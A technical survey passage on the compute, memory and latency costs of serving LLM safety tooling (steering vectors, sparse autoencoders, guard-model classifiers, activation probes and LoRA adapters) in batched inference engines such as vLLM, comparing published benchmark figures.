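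Steering through a sparse autoencoder can need far more memory and computation than adding a plain vector. An autoencoder with 65,536 features, for example, has about 537 million weights in its encoder and decoder. Running it at one layer takes 1.07 GB of memory and adds about 7 per cent to the model's arithmetic. An operator who only wants to increase a feature can avoid running the autoencoder by adding that feature's decoder vector directly.

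These operation counts don't predict waiting time well. An 8B guard model that reads a 500-token prompt and a 300-token response once does about as much arithmetic as the protected model did. But the protected model wrote the response in 300 successive steps, which take about three seconds at 10 ms each. The guard model can read the finished text in one pass lasting tens of milliseconds. A guard model that checks each token as it is generated loses most of this advantage because it must also run once per token.

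### Is a steering prompt as cheap as a vector?

In *On representation steering* (2025), Zhengxuan Wu, one of the researchers behind RePS, objects to claims that steering has low overhead when they don't compare it with prompting. Conversations now often run to thousands of tokens, so 50 to 400 tokens of instructions add little. A vector adds even less, but it requires an extra file and changes to the serving software. On this view, low overhead is no reason to prefer steering over prompting, so steering needs another advantage, such as resistance to users who try to override the prompt.

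The conclusion is mostly sound, but the numbers need correcting. Wu sets the key and value widths at 64 each for a whole layer, which is closer to the width of a single attention head. With 32 layers, this gives a cache of 4,096 numbers per token, as many as in a steering vector. *Tail-Optimized Caching for LLM Inference* (2025) calculates 524,288 bytes per token, 64 times Wu's figure, for Vicuna-7B, an older model with full-width keys and values. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache is 16 times Wu's figure, so a 100-token prompt takes as much memory as 1,600 steering vectors, not 100.

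The formula for the model's own arithmetic also leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which hold about four-fifths of the weights in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The post's table doesn't match its formula. For a 50-token prompt, the formula gives an overhead of about 0.014 per cent at every context length in the table, but the table shows it falling from 0.20 to 0.008 per cent.

Recomputed for Llama-3.1-8B, with the steering prompt counted as part of the total context, the shares are:

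| Total context | 100-token prompt: share of cache | 100-token prompt: share of arithmetic | 400-token prompt: share of cache | 400-token prompt: share of arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 19.5% | 0.34% | 78.1% | 1.37% |
| 4,096 tokens | 2.4% | 0.31% | 9.8% | 1.22% |
| 16,384 tokens | 0.6% | 0.22% | 2.4% | 0.89% |

The extra arithmetic is small in every case, but the extra memory is small only if the conversation is long or many requests share the prompt. Wu closes by claiming that such prompts add less than 0.06 per cent to compute or cache once the context passes 4,000 tokens, but that figure is too low for both. Even a 50-token prompt takes up 1.2 per cent of the cache at 4,096 tokens.

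During decode, the server spends much of its time reading memory, so the number of bytes it reads gives a better estimate of the delay. Suppose an H100 with a bandwidth of 3.3 TB per second serves 64 requests of 2,000 tokens each. Reading the weights takes 4.9 ms per step and reading the caches takes 5.1 ms. If the server reads the prompt's cache separately for every request, a 100-token prompt adds 0.25 ms, or 2.5 per cent, and a 1,000-token prompt adds 2.5 ms, or 25 per cent. Reading a steering vector takes a few nanoseconds, although steering can still slow the server down if it interferes with CUDA graphs or batching.

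Uncached prompt tokens also delay the first output token. *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on a safeguard for streamed responses, includes timings for the model without the safeguard. The first token took 103.5 ms with a 1,000-token prompt and 202.8 ms with a 2,048-token prompt, a difference of about 0.095 ms per additional prompt token. At that rate, 100 uncached tokens of instructions add about 9.5 ms.

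A change in answer length can matter more than all these differences. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 234 mathematics problems on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using vLLM on one H200. Adding a prompt of problem-solving advice reduced throughput from 51.4 to 46.4 tokens per second, but the answers were 27 per cent shorter in total, so the run took 13.3 hours instead of 16.5. Operators should therefore compare time per finished task as well as time per token.

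Liu and colleagues also propose a compromise between a prompt and a vector. They store keys and values for the instructions at only five of the model's 48 layers, which takes 10 KiB per instruction token instead of 96 KiB. Throughput stayed at 51.4 tokens per second.

### Where the classifier runs

The delay a classifier adds depends as much on when it runs as on its speed. If it checks the prompt before generation starts, the user waits for the check and then for prefill. With a 65 ms check and a 104 ms prefill, the first token arrives after 169 ms.

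If the classifier checks the prompt in parallel with prefill and the server holds the first token until both are done, the wait is the longer of the two times, or 104 ms in this example. The server wastes some work on prompts that it then blocks, but it blocks few prompts in ordinary traffic. Running the two in parallel saves less time if both models compete for the same GPU. OpenAI's guide for developers recommends parallel checks where speed matters more than wasted work, and checks beforehand where starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. For example, an agent that can send emails or delete files may do so before the check finishes.

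Checks can also run in parallel with one another. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends this for independent checks, especially those that wait for an outside service, but warns of errors if a check changes the input. For example, if one check removes personal data from a prompt while another is reading it, the result can depend on which finishes first.

Responses need a different arrangement, because the text to check does not exist yet. *SentGuard* gives formulas for the total delay. Its average response has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and one check takes 36 ms. For a model that produces 50 tokens per second, the formulas give the following times, counted from the start of decode:

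| Arrangement | First text appears | Response complete |
|---|---|---|
| Check the whole response at the end | 3.24 s | 3.24 s |
| Pause generation to check each chunk | 0.24 s | 3.78 s |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 0.24 s | 3.24 s |

The last arrangement, pipelining, checks each chunk while the model writes the next one. Writing ten tokens takes 200 ms, so each 36 ms check finishes before the next chunk is ready, and only the final check adds to the total time. The user still waits until the first chunk is written and checked, instead of seeing the first token after 20 ms. The formulas assume that a check takes 36 ms whether it covers one chunk or the whole response.

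### Measured latencies

*Predict, Don't React* measures whether its classifier, StreamGuard, can keep up when it checks every token. The key quantity is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\text{time for one verdict}}{\text{time for the model to produce one token}}$$

If ρ is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the model finishes the next one. If ρ is between 1 and 2, about one more token reaches the user before the server can stop the response. The measurements are averages over the 1,024 tokens that follow a 1,024-token prefix. They were taken on H100 GPUs with the Hugging Face library instead of an optimised serving engine.

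| StreamGuard version | Time per verdict | ρ with Llama-3-8B (9.8 ms per token) | ρ with Llama-3-70B (99.2 ms per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

The 70B model generates tokens slowly enough for any of these classifiers to keep up easily, but the 8B classifier has only 0.3 ms to spare when running alongside an 8B model. Since 0.969 is a ratio of averages, individual verdicts can still be late. StreamGuard stops a response only after two consecutive harmful verdicts, so at least two flagged tokens reach the user unless the server holds tokens back.

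The added time can also be nearly constant. *ADTGuard* delayed the first token by 22 to 25 ms, whether the prompt had 128 or 2,048 tokens. This nearly doubled the wait for the shortest prompt, from 24.7 to 46.3 ms, but added 13 per cent for the longest. Over a whole response, the safeguard added about 2.3 ms per token, or 12 per cent.

Guard models that judge a complete text are slower per call, but they make fewer calls. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, describe a guard model that writes a label and then an explanation. Over 1,024 texts, the median time was 65 ms to the label and 653 ms to the end of the explanation. The server can act on the label immediately and save the explanation for later review. In a separate test on one 80 GB H100 with vLLM, they limited each guard model's output to two tokens. Protect's median time fell to 26 ms, probably because its full label includes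 opening and closing tags that take several tokens to write.

A smaller classifier is not necessarily faster. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder with 33 million weights to turn a prompt into 384 numbers, which a second program, such as a set of decision trees, classifies. Its tests ran one prompt at a time on a T4, a GPU that is older and much slower than the H100. The table compares the version that uses LightGBM decision trees with the guard models tested on the H100.

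| Classifier | GPU | Calls | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 7B | H100 | 1,024 | 21.6 ms | 51.4 ms |
| Protect | H100 | 1,024 | 26.4 ms | 70.3 ms |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | H100 | 1,024 | 28.3 ms | 61.0 ms |
| Reflex-Guard with LightGBM | T4 | 100 | 41.7 ms | 284.7 ms |

A fair comparison of guard models and small encoders would need the same GPU and the same texts. Ahmed and colleagues cite 255 ms for Llama Guard 2 as evidence that guard models are too slow for live use, but a 12-billion-weight guard model on the H100 had a lower median latency than their small encoder on the T4. Input length also affects latency. Avinash and colleagues attribute most of the variation between their three guard models to prompt templates, which give the same user text a different number of input tokens.

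Much of that template can be cached in advance. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), fixed instructions make up about 93 per cent of the guard model's input, so prefix caching eliminates most of the input processing. The guard model then generates a single token, "allow" or "block".

### The slowest calls

The headline latency for Reflex-Guard is 37.6 ms, the sum of the average times for the encoder and the decision trees. The mean end-to-end time, which includes data conversion and other overheads, was 54.9 ms. The slowest 1 per cent of calls took about 285 ms or more, but this is a rough estimate because only 100 calls were timed and the figure depends on one or two of them.

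Average latency can hide slow calls. If this classifier ran in parallel with a 104 ms prefill, a call taking the mean 54.9 ms would add no delay, but the slowest 1 per cent of calls would each add at least 181 ms. A user who sends 20 messages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one such delay, if slow calls occur independently.

The chance rises further when one request needs several verdicts. Protect has separate adapters for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. If all four run in parallel, the server must wait for the slowest, and there is about a 4 per cent chance that at least one call is among its adapter's slowest 1 per cent. A classifier that checks every token of a 500-token response makes 500 calls, so about five will be among the slowest 1 per cent. If the server holds tokens until their verdicts arrive, the user may see the text stall.

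In a cascade, escalated requests take longer because they go through both classifiers. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, gives a typical limit of 50 ms for checks before generation, and describes a cascade that settles about 95 per cent of prompts on a CPU and sends the rest to a Huawei Ascend 910C accelerator. The cascade averages 41.6 ms, but 5 per cent of calls take more than 76 ms. The escalation threshold is chosen to limit only the average time, so some users can still wait well over 50 ms.

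A latency target should specify a percentile and a load. *Persona Guardrail* sets a target of 90 per cent of calls finishing within 100 ms, and reports that 99th-percentile latency rises from 77 ms at 5 requests per second to 104 ms at 50.

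## How do steering and activation probes run inside a shared batch?

Steering vectors and linear activation probes require very little computation compared with the model itself. On a busy server, however, the engine must apply each vector or probe to the right user's tokens while still using continuous batching, CUDA graphs and prefix caching.

### One batch, many vectors

Each row of the batch matrix is one token of one request, so every row can have its own steering. The engine can store all its steering vectors in one table, with a vector of zeros as entry 0. It also keeps two lists with one entry per row: the number $k_r$ of the row's vector and the steering strength $\alpha_r$. At the steered layer it computes

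$$h'_r = h_r + \alpha_r\, v_{k_r}$$

Take the 203-row step described earlier, with three requests in decode and one in prefill:

| Rows | Request | Vector | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, decode | 1 (formality) | 1.5 |
| 1 | B, decode | 0 (zeros) | 0 |
| 2 | C, decode | 1 (formality) | −1 |
| 3–202 | D, prefill | 2 (refusal) | 2 |

A gets formal answers, C gets casual ones, and B's hidden states do not change. At the next step D contributes only one row, so the engine rewrites the lists for a batch of four. If the operator wants to steer only responses, D's rows get vector 0 during prefill.

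The lookup works inside a CUDA graph because the operation, the shapes and the addresses stay the same while the contents of the table and lists change. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) describes the same technique for a model's ordinary inputs. The engine reserves the buffers in advance and refills them for each batch. To add a steering vector, the operator only has to write 8 KiB into a free slot of the table.

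Existing systems differ in how they find the right rows. *vLLM-Lens*, a UK government plugin for vLLM, reads the boundaries between requests from the engine (0, 1, 2, 3 and 203 in this example) and steers only the rows that belong to the target request. ORIGAMI, built by Blum and colleagues at the Technion in Israel, uses a table with one bit for each pair of request and function. The engine refills the table at every step, and each function reads its own bits on the GPU. A bit can turn a function on or off but cannot set its strength, so a service that sets a separate strength for each request also needs a list like the one above.

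Conditional steering can also run entirely on the GPU. In ORIGAMI's version of CAST, an operation at the condition layer writes a yes or no for each token into a small area of GPU memory, and the steering operations at later layers read it to determine whether to steer that token. This differs slightly from the original method, in which the server decides once from the whole prompt.

### Why a small addition can be slow

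Researchers usually steer a model by attaching a Python function, called a hook, to one of its layers. Python does not run during a CUDA graph replay, so the engine has to turn the graphs off and launch every GPU operation separately (eager execution). This slows the whole step, including the rows of users who have no steering.

Suppose a decode step has 400 operations and the CPU takes 10 microseconds to launch each one, or 4 ms in total. If the GPU takes 20 ms to run them, the CPU can queue operations well ahead and the launches cause little delay. If the GPU takes only 2 ms, it spends half of each step waiting for the CPU. This is why Liu and colleagues expect launch overhead to matter more as GPUs get faster and each operation gets shorter.

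Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of EasySteer, an open-source steering framework for vLLM. EasySteer wraps each layer of the model in code that intercepts and changes the hidden states. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers, on one A6000 GPU. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so the answers stayed the same length and the comparison measured overhead alone. The table shows the loss of speed compared with unsteered vLLM, for outputs of up to 128 tokens (short) and up to 2,048 tokens (long).

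| Steering | One request, short | One request, long | Batch, short | Batch, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All 28 layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

In the first column, a token took 14.8 ms without steering, 16.5 ms with one steered layer and 18.8 ms with all 28. The first layer added 1.7 ms, and each of the other 27 added about 0.08 ms. Even 0.08 ms is far longer than a GPU needs to add 1,536 numbers. Most of the overhead probably comes from Python code that runs once per step, regardless of how many layers are steered.

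The same overhead is a smaller share of a longer step, so the losses are lower in a batch, lower still with long outputs, and higher for small models. A 70B Llama model has about 47 times as many weights as this one but fewer than three times as many layers. If the overheads per step and per layer stayed the same, steering all 80 layers would add about 8 ms to the 99 ms per token measured earlier for Llama-3-70B, a loss of about 8 per cent instead of 21 per cent.

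These figures may still understate how much hooks slow generation. The unsteered model needed 14.8 ms per token, although the A6000 can read the model's 3 GB of weights in about 4 ms. The gap suggests kernel launches already took up much of the time, as they would if the baseline also ran without CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer in eager mode with a baseline that used CUDA graphs, and found that four steering methods cut throughput on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 56 to 82 per cent.

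Xu and colleagues also report that EasySteer is 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two older steering frameworks. Both older frameworks run on the Hugging Face Transformers library, which *vLLM-Lens* reports is roughly ten times slower than vLLM even without steering. Much of the speed-up therefore comes from the serving engine.

### Steering inside the CUDA graph

ORIGAMI instead makes steering part of the recording. Before the server starts, its compiler inserts each control function into the model's code, and the engine then records everything as one CUDA graph. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods for reading or changing a model's internal state and implemented ten representative ones, including unconditional steering, CAST, a hallucination probe and sparse autoencoders.

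They tested these on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large, using eight A100 GPUs for Mistral Large and two for each of the others. Each run sent 250 real user prompts as fast as the server could accept them, with inputs of 512 tokens and outputs of 128. The baseline was ordinary vLLM with CUDA graphs. They ran each configuration ten times and discarded the first three runs.

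With ORIGAMI, steering one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct increased inter-token latency by 1.2 per cent. The same steering increased it by 154 per cent in NNsight and 443 per cent in TransformerLens, two research tools that use eager execution. Across all models and the nine functions other than autoencoders, ORIGAMI lowered throughput by 1.84 per cent on average. Steering at every layer lowered it the most, and a probe on one layer was among the functions that lowered it the least.

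Differences of around one per cent need some caution, because Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some functions than without any. The extra code and buffers happened to improve how its data lined up in memory. The test measured only speed. It fixed the output length and used random steering vectors where no published ones existed, so the results leave out any change in the length of answers.

EasySteer has since added a mode that runs simple steering inside the CUDA graph with overhead about as low as ORIGAMI's, but this mode does not support conditional steering. For more complex functions, EasySteer splits the graph and runs Python between the segments, which lowered throughput by up to 39 per cent in Blum and colleagues' tests. SGLang also allows such breaks in its graphs. A single break is acceptable, but steering at all 32 layers would need 32 breaks in every step.

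IBM's open-source plugin for vLLM has made a similar change. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version released in November 2026 that builds steering and hidden-state capture into the engine's CUDA graphs by default. Python hooks remain available, but only in eager mode. A configuration file sets the steering method, vector, strength and layers, and each request can override these settings. Ko and colleagues describe the slowdown in decode as small but give no figure.

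Ko and Chen (2026) timed the earlier version of the plugin in a demonstration in *vLLM.hook*. Phi-3-mini took 2.672 seconds without steering and 2.712 seconds with it, a difference of 1.5 per cent. The same steering took 25.122 seconds with Hugging Face Transformers. They do not state the batch size or whether the unsteered run used CUDA graphs, so the 1.5 per cent difference may not hold on a busy server.

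### Switching functions on and off

ORIGAMI can turn off a function inside a CUDA graph by disabling its operations in the recorded graph between two steps, so the GPU skips them. Normally the function could not be removed, because the recording is fixed. The operator could cancel its effect by giving every row the zero vector, but the GPU would still do the additions.

Blum and colleagues tested this by running six functions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and disabling one every 200 seconds while the server kept answering requests. They report that throughput with all six active was 9.7 per cent below that of ordinary vLLM, although their published figures of 6,815 and 7,435 tokens per second differ by only 8.3 per cent. With all six disabled, throughput matched that of ordinary vLLM. An operator can therefore install functions in advance and activate them only when needed.

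Disabling a function takes microseconds. Without this feature, the operator has to restart the server, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B. About 70 per cent of that time went on recording CUDA graphs again. During a restart the server answers nobody, and requests in progress lose their KV caches. (The paper elsewhere describes its switching as 1,000 times as fast as a restart, which would mean tens of milliseconds. Users would not notice that either.)

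Sparse autoencoders are harder to run because they also need a lot of memory. Running one autoencoder on one layer increased inter-token latency by 2.6 to 9.1 per cent, depending on the model. Running autoencoders on five layers increased it by 13.5 to 42.8 per cent and lowered throughput by up to 29.9 per cent.

Five autoencoders took up 11.5 GB on each of the four A100 GPUs running Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The server could run about 35 requests at once with them and about 50 without them. These limits follow almost directly from the size of the KV cache, which was about 20,000 blocks with the autoencoders and 30,000 without them. At the usual 16 tokens per block, that is 320,000 and 480,000 tokens. Each request had about 6,000 tokens of input and 6,000 of output, so it held about 9,000 tokens on average while it ran, and the cache had room for about 36 and 53 requests.

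Giving this memory to the KV cache is awkward because a CUDA graph contains fixed addresses. ORIGAMI keeps the addresses and changes the physical memory behind them. When the operator disables the autoencoders, ORIGAMI copies their weights to the CPU's memory and attaches the freed GPU memory to address ranges it reserved for the KV cache at startup. Disabling the computation alone raised the rate of completed requests by 12 per cent, and releasing the memory raised it by a further 20 per cent. Reactivating the autoencoders interrupted 15 requests, which the server had to process again.

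### Reading hidden states for a probe

A probe changes nothing in the forward pass, so its overhead depends mostly on how much data leaves the GPU. If Llama-3.1-8B processes 20,000 prompt tokens per second, the hidden states from one layer are about 160 MB per second, and those from all 32 layers are about 5 GB per second. A probe that runs on the GPU produces only a few bytes per request. Blum and colleagues copy these bytes to the CPU at the end of a step, when the engine already exchanges data with the CPU to schedule the next step.

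Exporting whole hidden states is more useful for research or for training new probes, but it is slower. *vLLM-Lens* was about 20 per cent slower than ordinary vLLM when it extracted one layer of OPT-30B for every token. vLLM also has a built-in export method that reuses code from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses several tokens and the main model checks them. Some draft models need the main model's hidden states, so this code could already move them.

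Project DMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction* compares that method with the project's own tool, DMI, during prefill:

| Batch size | Throughput loss with vLLM's method | Throughput loss with DMI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.4% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 34.9% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 40.1% | 6.9% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 2.4% |
| 32 | 41.7% | 2.7% |

DMI copies data into a staging area and exports it while the model continues with the next step. It lost less throughput even though it recorded much more than hidden states, including keys, values and attention outputs. The DMI paper, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026), reports an overhead below 7 per cent for both live serving and offline jobs. In the developers' own benchmark, the overhead exceeds 7 per cent at batch sizes of 1 and 4, so the reported figure is more accurate for busy servers than for quiet ones.

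Some detectors read attention scores (the weights $a_{ij}$ in the attention formula) instead of hidden states. Modern engines compute attention in small tiles and discard the scores along the way. Computing the scores a second time increased inter-token latency by 22.7 per cent on prompts of about 16,000 tokens. Blum and colleagues modified the attention program to keep only scores above a threshold, which cut the increase to 4.9 per cent. A token's scores in each attention head and layer add up to 1, so a threshold of 0.01 leaves at most 100 of them to keep, however long the prompt is.

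Attention-based detection can still add much less delay than running a guard model. In Ko and Chen's demonstration on an eight-billion-parameter Granite model, a request took 1.060 seconds without any check, 1.072 seconds with prompt injection detection based on the model's own attention, and 1.153 seconds with detection by a separate call to the same model.

### Models spread over several GPUs

Large models do not fit on one GPU, so servers often use tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a layer's update to the hidden state. The GPUs then sum these parts and share the total, so each holds the same complete hidden state before the next operation.

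The steering vector has to go in after that sum, and on every GPU. If four GPUs each added $\alpha v$ to their own part $o_g$ beforehand, the result would be

$$h + \sum_{g=1}^{4}(o_g + \alpha v) = h + \sum_{g=1}^{4} o_g + 4\alpha v$$

which is four times the intended strength. If only one GPU added the vector after the sum, the GPUs would continue with different hidden states. *vLLM-Lens* accordingly steers on all GPUs but records hidden states on only one, since the other copies are identical. Steering inside the attention mechanism is different again: each GPU holds only some of the attention heads and needs only the matching slice of the vector.

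ORIGAMI's measurements all used tensor parallelism, so its 1.2 per cent figure already includes any added coordination between two GPUs. *vLLM-Lens* has run on much larger models. It tested three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations with the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.5 in under four and a half minutes on 16 H100 GPUs.

*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) describes steering models of up to 70 billion parameters on four A6000 GPUs. Raising the steering strength steadily shifted the models' answers. The paper reports that steering caused no loss of throughput, but its main timing comparison is for a tool that reads the layers, not for steering, and the caption of one speed table still has a reminder to replace dummy values. The paper is better evidence that steering works across GPUs than that it leaves throughput unchanged.

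### Steering and prefix caching

Prefix caching is the hardest optimization to combine with steering. If the server adds a vector after layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of layers 1 to 15 stay the same, but those of layers 16 to 32 change. A prompt cache computed with one vector is therefore wrong for a request that uses another vector, a different strength or no steering.

Suppose two customers share a 500-token system prompt. The engine adds a strong refusal vector at every token of customer A's requests and no vector to customer B's. A's request arrives first and fills the cache, so the engine reuses A's keys and values for the system prompt when B's request arrives. B's remaining tokens get the zero vector, but they attend to a system prompt that the model processed while steered towards refusal. B may get unexplained refusals, which may disappear once the engine evicts the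 cached prompt.

Research on fine-tuned models suggests that such a mix-up can change behaviour noticeably. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) finds that when a model continues from a KV cache made by a differently trained version of itself, learned conventions and dispositions can transfer with the cache. It also cites an experiment in which most instruction-tuned models became more harmful when they reused their base model's cache. Steering changes the cache differently from training, so the size of the effect may differ.

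Whether the mix-up occurs depends on what goes into the fingerprint of each cached block. vLLM lists the tokens, the identity of any LoRA adapter, fingerprints of any images and an optional text called a cache salt, but no steering vector. Unless the steering plugin adds one, vLLM treats a steered and an unsteered request with the same text as identical.

The cache salt can solve this problem. It exists to protect privacy, because without it an attacker could learn from response times whether someone else had recently sent the same text. The engine includes the salt in the first block's fingerprint, and since each fingerprint depends on the previous one, requests with different salts share no blocks. An operator can build the salt from the vector's name, its strength and the steered layers. If each customer already has a private salt, the operator has to add the steering settings to it.

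This remedy requires a separate copy of the shared prompt for each combination of vector and strength. For a 500-token prompt, each copy takes 65.5 MB, or 8,000 times the 8 KiB of the vector. On the 24 GB card described earlier, sharing the beginning of the prompt raised the limit from 15 requests to 139. That limit falls to about 100 with five steering settings in use and about 60 with ten. If every user has a different strength, it falls back to 15. An operator who offers a slider for formality would do better to give it three or four positions than a continuous range.

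Another remedy is to steer only the response, as Panickssery and colleagues did. All requests can then share an unsteered prompt. However, vLLM also caches full blocks of generated text, and in a conversation the model's first answer becomes part of the next prompt. If that answer is still in the cache, the engine reuses its steered keys and values. If it has been evicted, the model processes the same text again without steering. The second answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was between turns. To avoid this, the operator can have the engine steer earlier answers again during prefill and use a salt to keep requests with other steering settings from reusing those blocks. This requires tracking which parts of the prompt the model wrote. The salt also applies from the first block, so requests with different salts can't share the cached system prompt.

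Steering can also modify the KV cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) adds vectors to the prompt's stored keys and values, which influence later tokens through attention. Decoding then needs no extra operation, which avoids the problem with CUDA graphs. The engine still has to keep the altered copy separate from the original.

ORIGAMI does not yet solve the conflict. Requests with the same cached prefix cannot use different functions, which Blum and colleagues list as a limitation. This seriously restricts a service that uses one long system prompt but steers the model differently for each customer, which is otherwise the case that per-request steering suits best.

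Reusing a cached beginning also causes a problem for probes, because the engine skips the forward pass for those tokens and produces no hidden states for the probe to read. This hardly matters for a system prompt that the operator wrote. But in a long conversation, the skipped tokens include the user's earlier messages, and a probe that averages its scores over the whole exchange would miss them. The server can store the earlier scores with the conversation, which takes a few bytes per token, compared with 128 KiB for the token's keys and values.

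## How do fine-tuned variants and guard models share a busy server?

A DPO-tuned model with merged weights is as easy to serve as the original, but every user gets the same behaviour. An operator who wants a strict model for a school and a more permissive one for a security company needs two sets of weights.

One option is to run a full model for each policy. Four 8B models at 16 GB each take up 64 GB of an 80 GB GPU, leaving little room for KV caches. Separate models also split the traffic into smaller batches. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with short texts, a decode step takes 11 ms for one request and 13 ms for 32. If four models with eight requests each take turns on the GPU, generating one token for every request takes at least 44 ms, compared with 13 ms if one model serves all 32.

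In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared ways to serve fine-tuned variants of Llama-7B on an 80 GB A100 GPU. Five copies of the model, each with a LoRA adapter merged into its weights, completed 2.04 requests per second, while one shared base model with five separate adapters completed 8.05. With 100 merged copies, the GPU ran out of memory. They also tried keeping one model and merging a different adapter into it whenever the traffic required. This was fastest for a single adapter, but with more than two the GPU spent too much time switching.

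### One base model, many adapters

An adapter that stays separate from the base model lets requests with different policies share a batch. For row $r$ of the batch, whose request uses adapter $k_r$, each adapted matrix produces

$$y_r = W_0 h_r + B_{k_r}\,(A_{k_r} h_r)$$

The first term uses the same weights for every row, so the engine computes it as one large multiplication and reads $W_0$ once. The second term needs different matrices for different rows. Punica and S-LoRA, two research systems from 2023, made the second term efficient by computing it in groups.

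Punica places rows that use the same adapter next to each other in the batch and records where each group ends. A "shrink" operation then multiplies each group by its own $A$, which reduces a hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 16 for a rank-16 adapter. An "expand" operation multiplies the result by $B$ to restore the full width, then adds the product to the base model's output. Each operation handles all the groups in a single launch, so the server does not have to loop over the adapters.

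Requests that use the same adapter share the work of reading it from memory. Chen and colleagues timed both adapter operations together for one weight matrix. At rank 16, the operations took about 42 microseconds for a single request and at most 45 for 64 requests that shared adapters. When each of the 64 requests used a different adapter, the time rose to 75 microseconds at rank 16 and 118 at rank 64.

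These differences are small compared with the rest of the model's computation. On Llama 2 70B, spread over eight GPUs, Punica produced 441 to 446 tokens per second regardless of how requests were divided among adapters. vLLM produced 457 when all requests used one model, but only 21 to 25 when they used several, because at the time it could not batch across adapters. Punica's reported 12-fold throughput gain comes from comparisons like this, in which the other systems mostly ran batches of one to three requests.

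S-LoRA keeps all adapters in main memory and copies only those in use to the GPU. On the GPU, the adapters share one pool of small memory pages with the KV caches, so adapters of different sizes leave few unusable gaps. The copying adds little delay because the server can load an adapter during one decode step and add the new request to the next. Chen and colleagues estimate that loading an adapter takes about 2 ms and a decode step about 30 ms.

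S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5 per cent, from 8.05 to 7.61 requests per second, when the number of adapters rose from 5 to 2,000. In most tests, throughput stopped falling at about 100 adapters, because a batch has room for a limited number of requests and therefore a limited number of different adapters. The overhead thus depends on how many adapters are active in the same step, and inactive ones take up only main memory.

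Current engines have this method built in. According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, users select an adapter by putting its name in the request in place of the model's, and the request can run alongside others for different adapters or the base model. The operator sets the highest rank allowed and how many adapters can be active together, each in its own memory slot. Setting the rank too high wastes memory, because every slot is sized for the largest permitted adapter. At a maximum rank of 64, a slot for Llama-3.1-8B takes 320 MiB even if it holds a rank-16 adapter that needs only 80 MiB.

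### When one batch contains 128 adapters

Newer measurements with larger batches show a much higher overhead. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran batches of 256 requests on an H100 with vLLM 0.30, released in September 2026. Raising the number of different adapters from 8 to 128 lengthened a decode step from 21.91 to 48.82 ms for Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.72 to 80.04 ms for Mistral-7B. Each step still produced 256 tokens, so the server generated less than half as many tokens per second.

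Some slowdown is unavoidable, because the GPU has to read every active adapter at each step. For Llama-3.1-8B, 128 rank-16 adapters take up 10.7 GB, which an H100 reads in about 3.3 ms. (The same number of steering vectors takes up 1 MiB.) But reading the rank-8 adapters in this test should take less than 2 ms, and the steps became 27 and 44 ms longer.

Much of the slowdown came from unnecessary work scheduled on the GPU. A GPU divides an operation into blocks, which in this example each cover 16 rows of the batch. The number of rows for each adapter is unknown in advance, and a CUDA graph needs a fixed size, so vLLM gives every adapter enough blocks for the whole batch. With 256 rows and 128 adapters, that makes 128 × 16 = 2,048 sets of blocks. If each adapter serves two requests, it needs only one of its 16 sets, and the other 15 start and stop without processing any rows.

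LoRazor's first remedy, GridTrim, records several CUDA graphs for different group sizes. At each step, the engine finds the adapter with the most rows and replays the smallest graph that covers that many rows. In the example, the largest group has two rows, so 128 sets are enough.

A long prompt can spoil this saving. If one adapter has 100 rows because it is processing a prompt, the next suitable graph allows for 128 rows, and all 128 adapters get eight sets each, or 1,024 in total. For the expand operation, GridTrim therefore gives every adapter one set and reserves 16 extra slots of eight sets each for large groups, for a total of 128 + 16 × 8 = 256 sets.

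GridTrim alone raised throughput by a factor of 2.33 on the 3B model and 2.44 on the 7B model. It performs the same adapter computation as before, so it should not reduce accuracy. The extra graphs used 1.61 GB of GPU memory on the 3B model.

The second remedy, StepTrim, switches from the adapter to the base model partway through a response. After each token, a small linear classifier uses the hidden state to estimate whether switching at that point would make the answer wrong. To train it, Li and colleagues completed the same partial answers with and without the adapter, and labelled a switch risky if only the completion with the adapter was correct.

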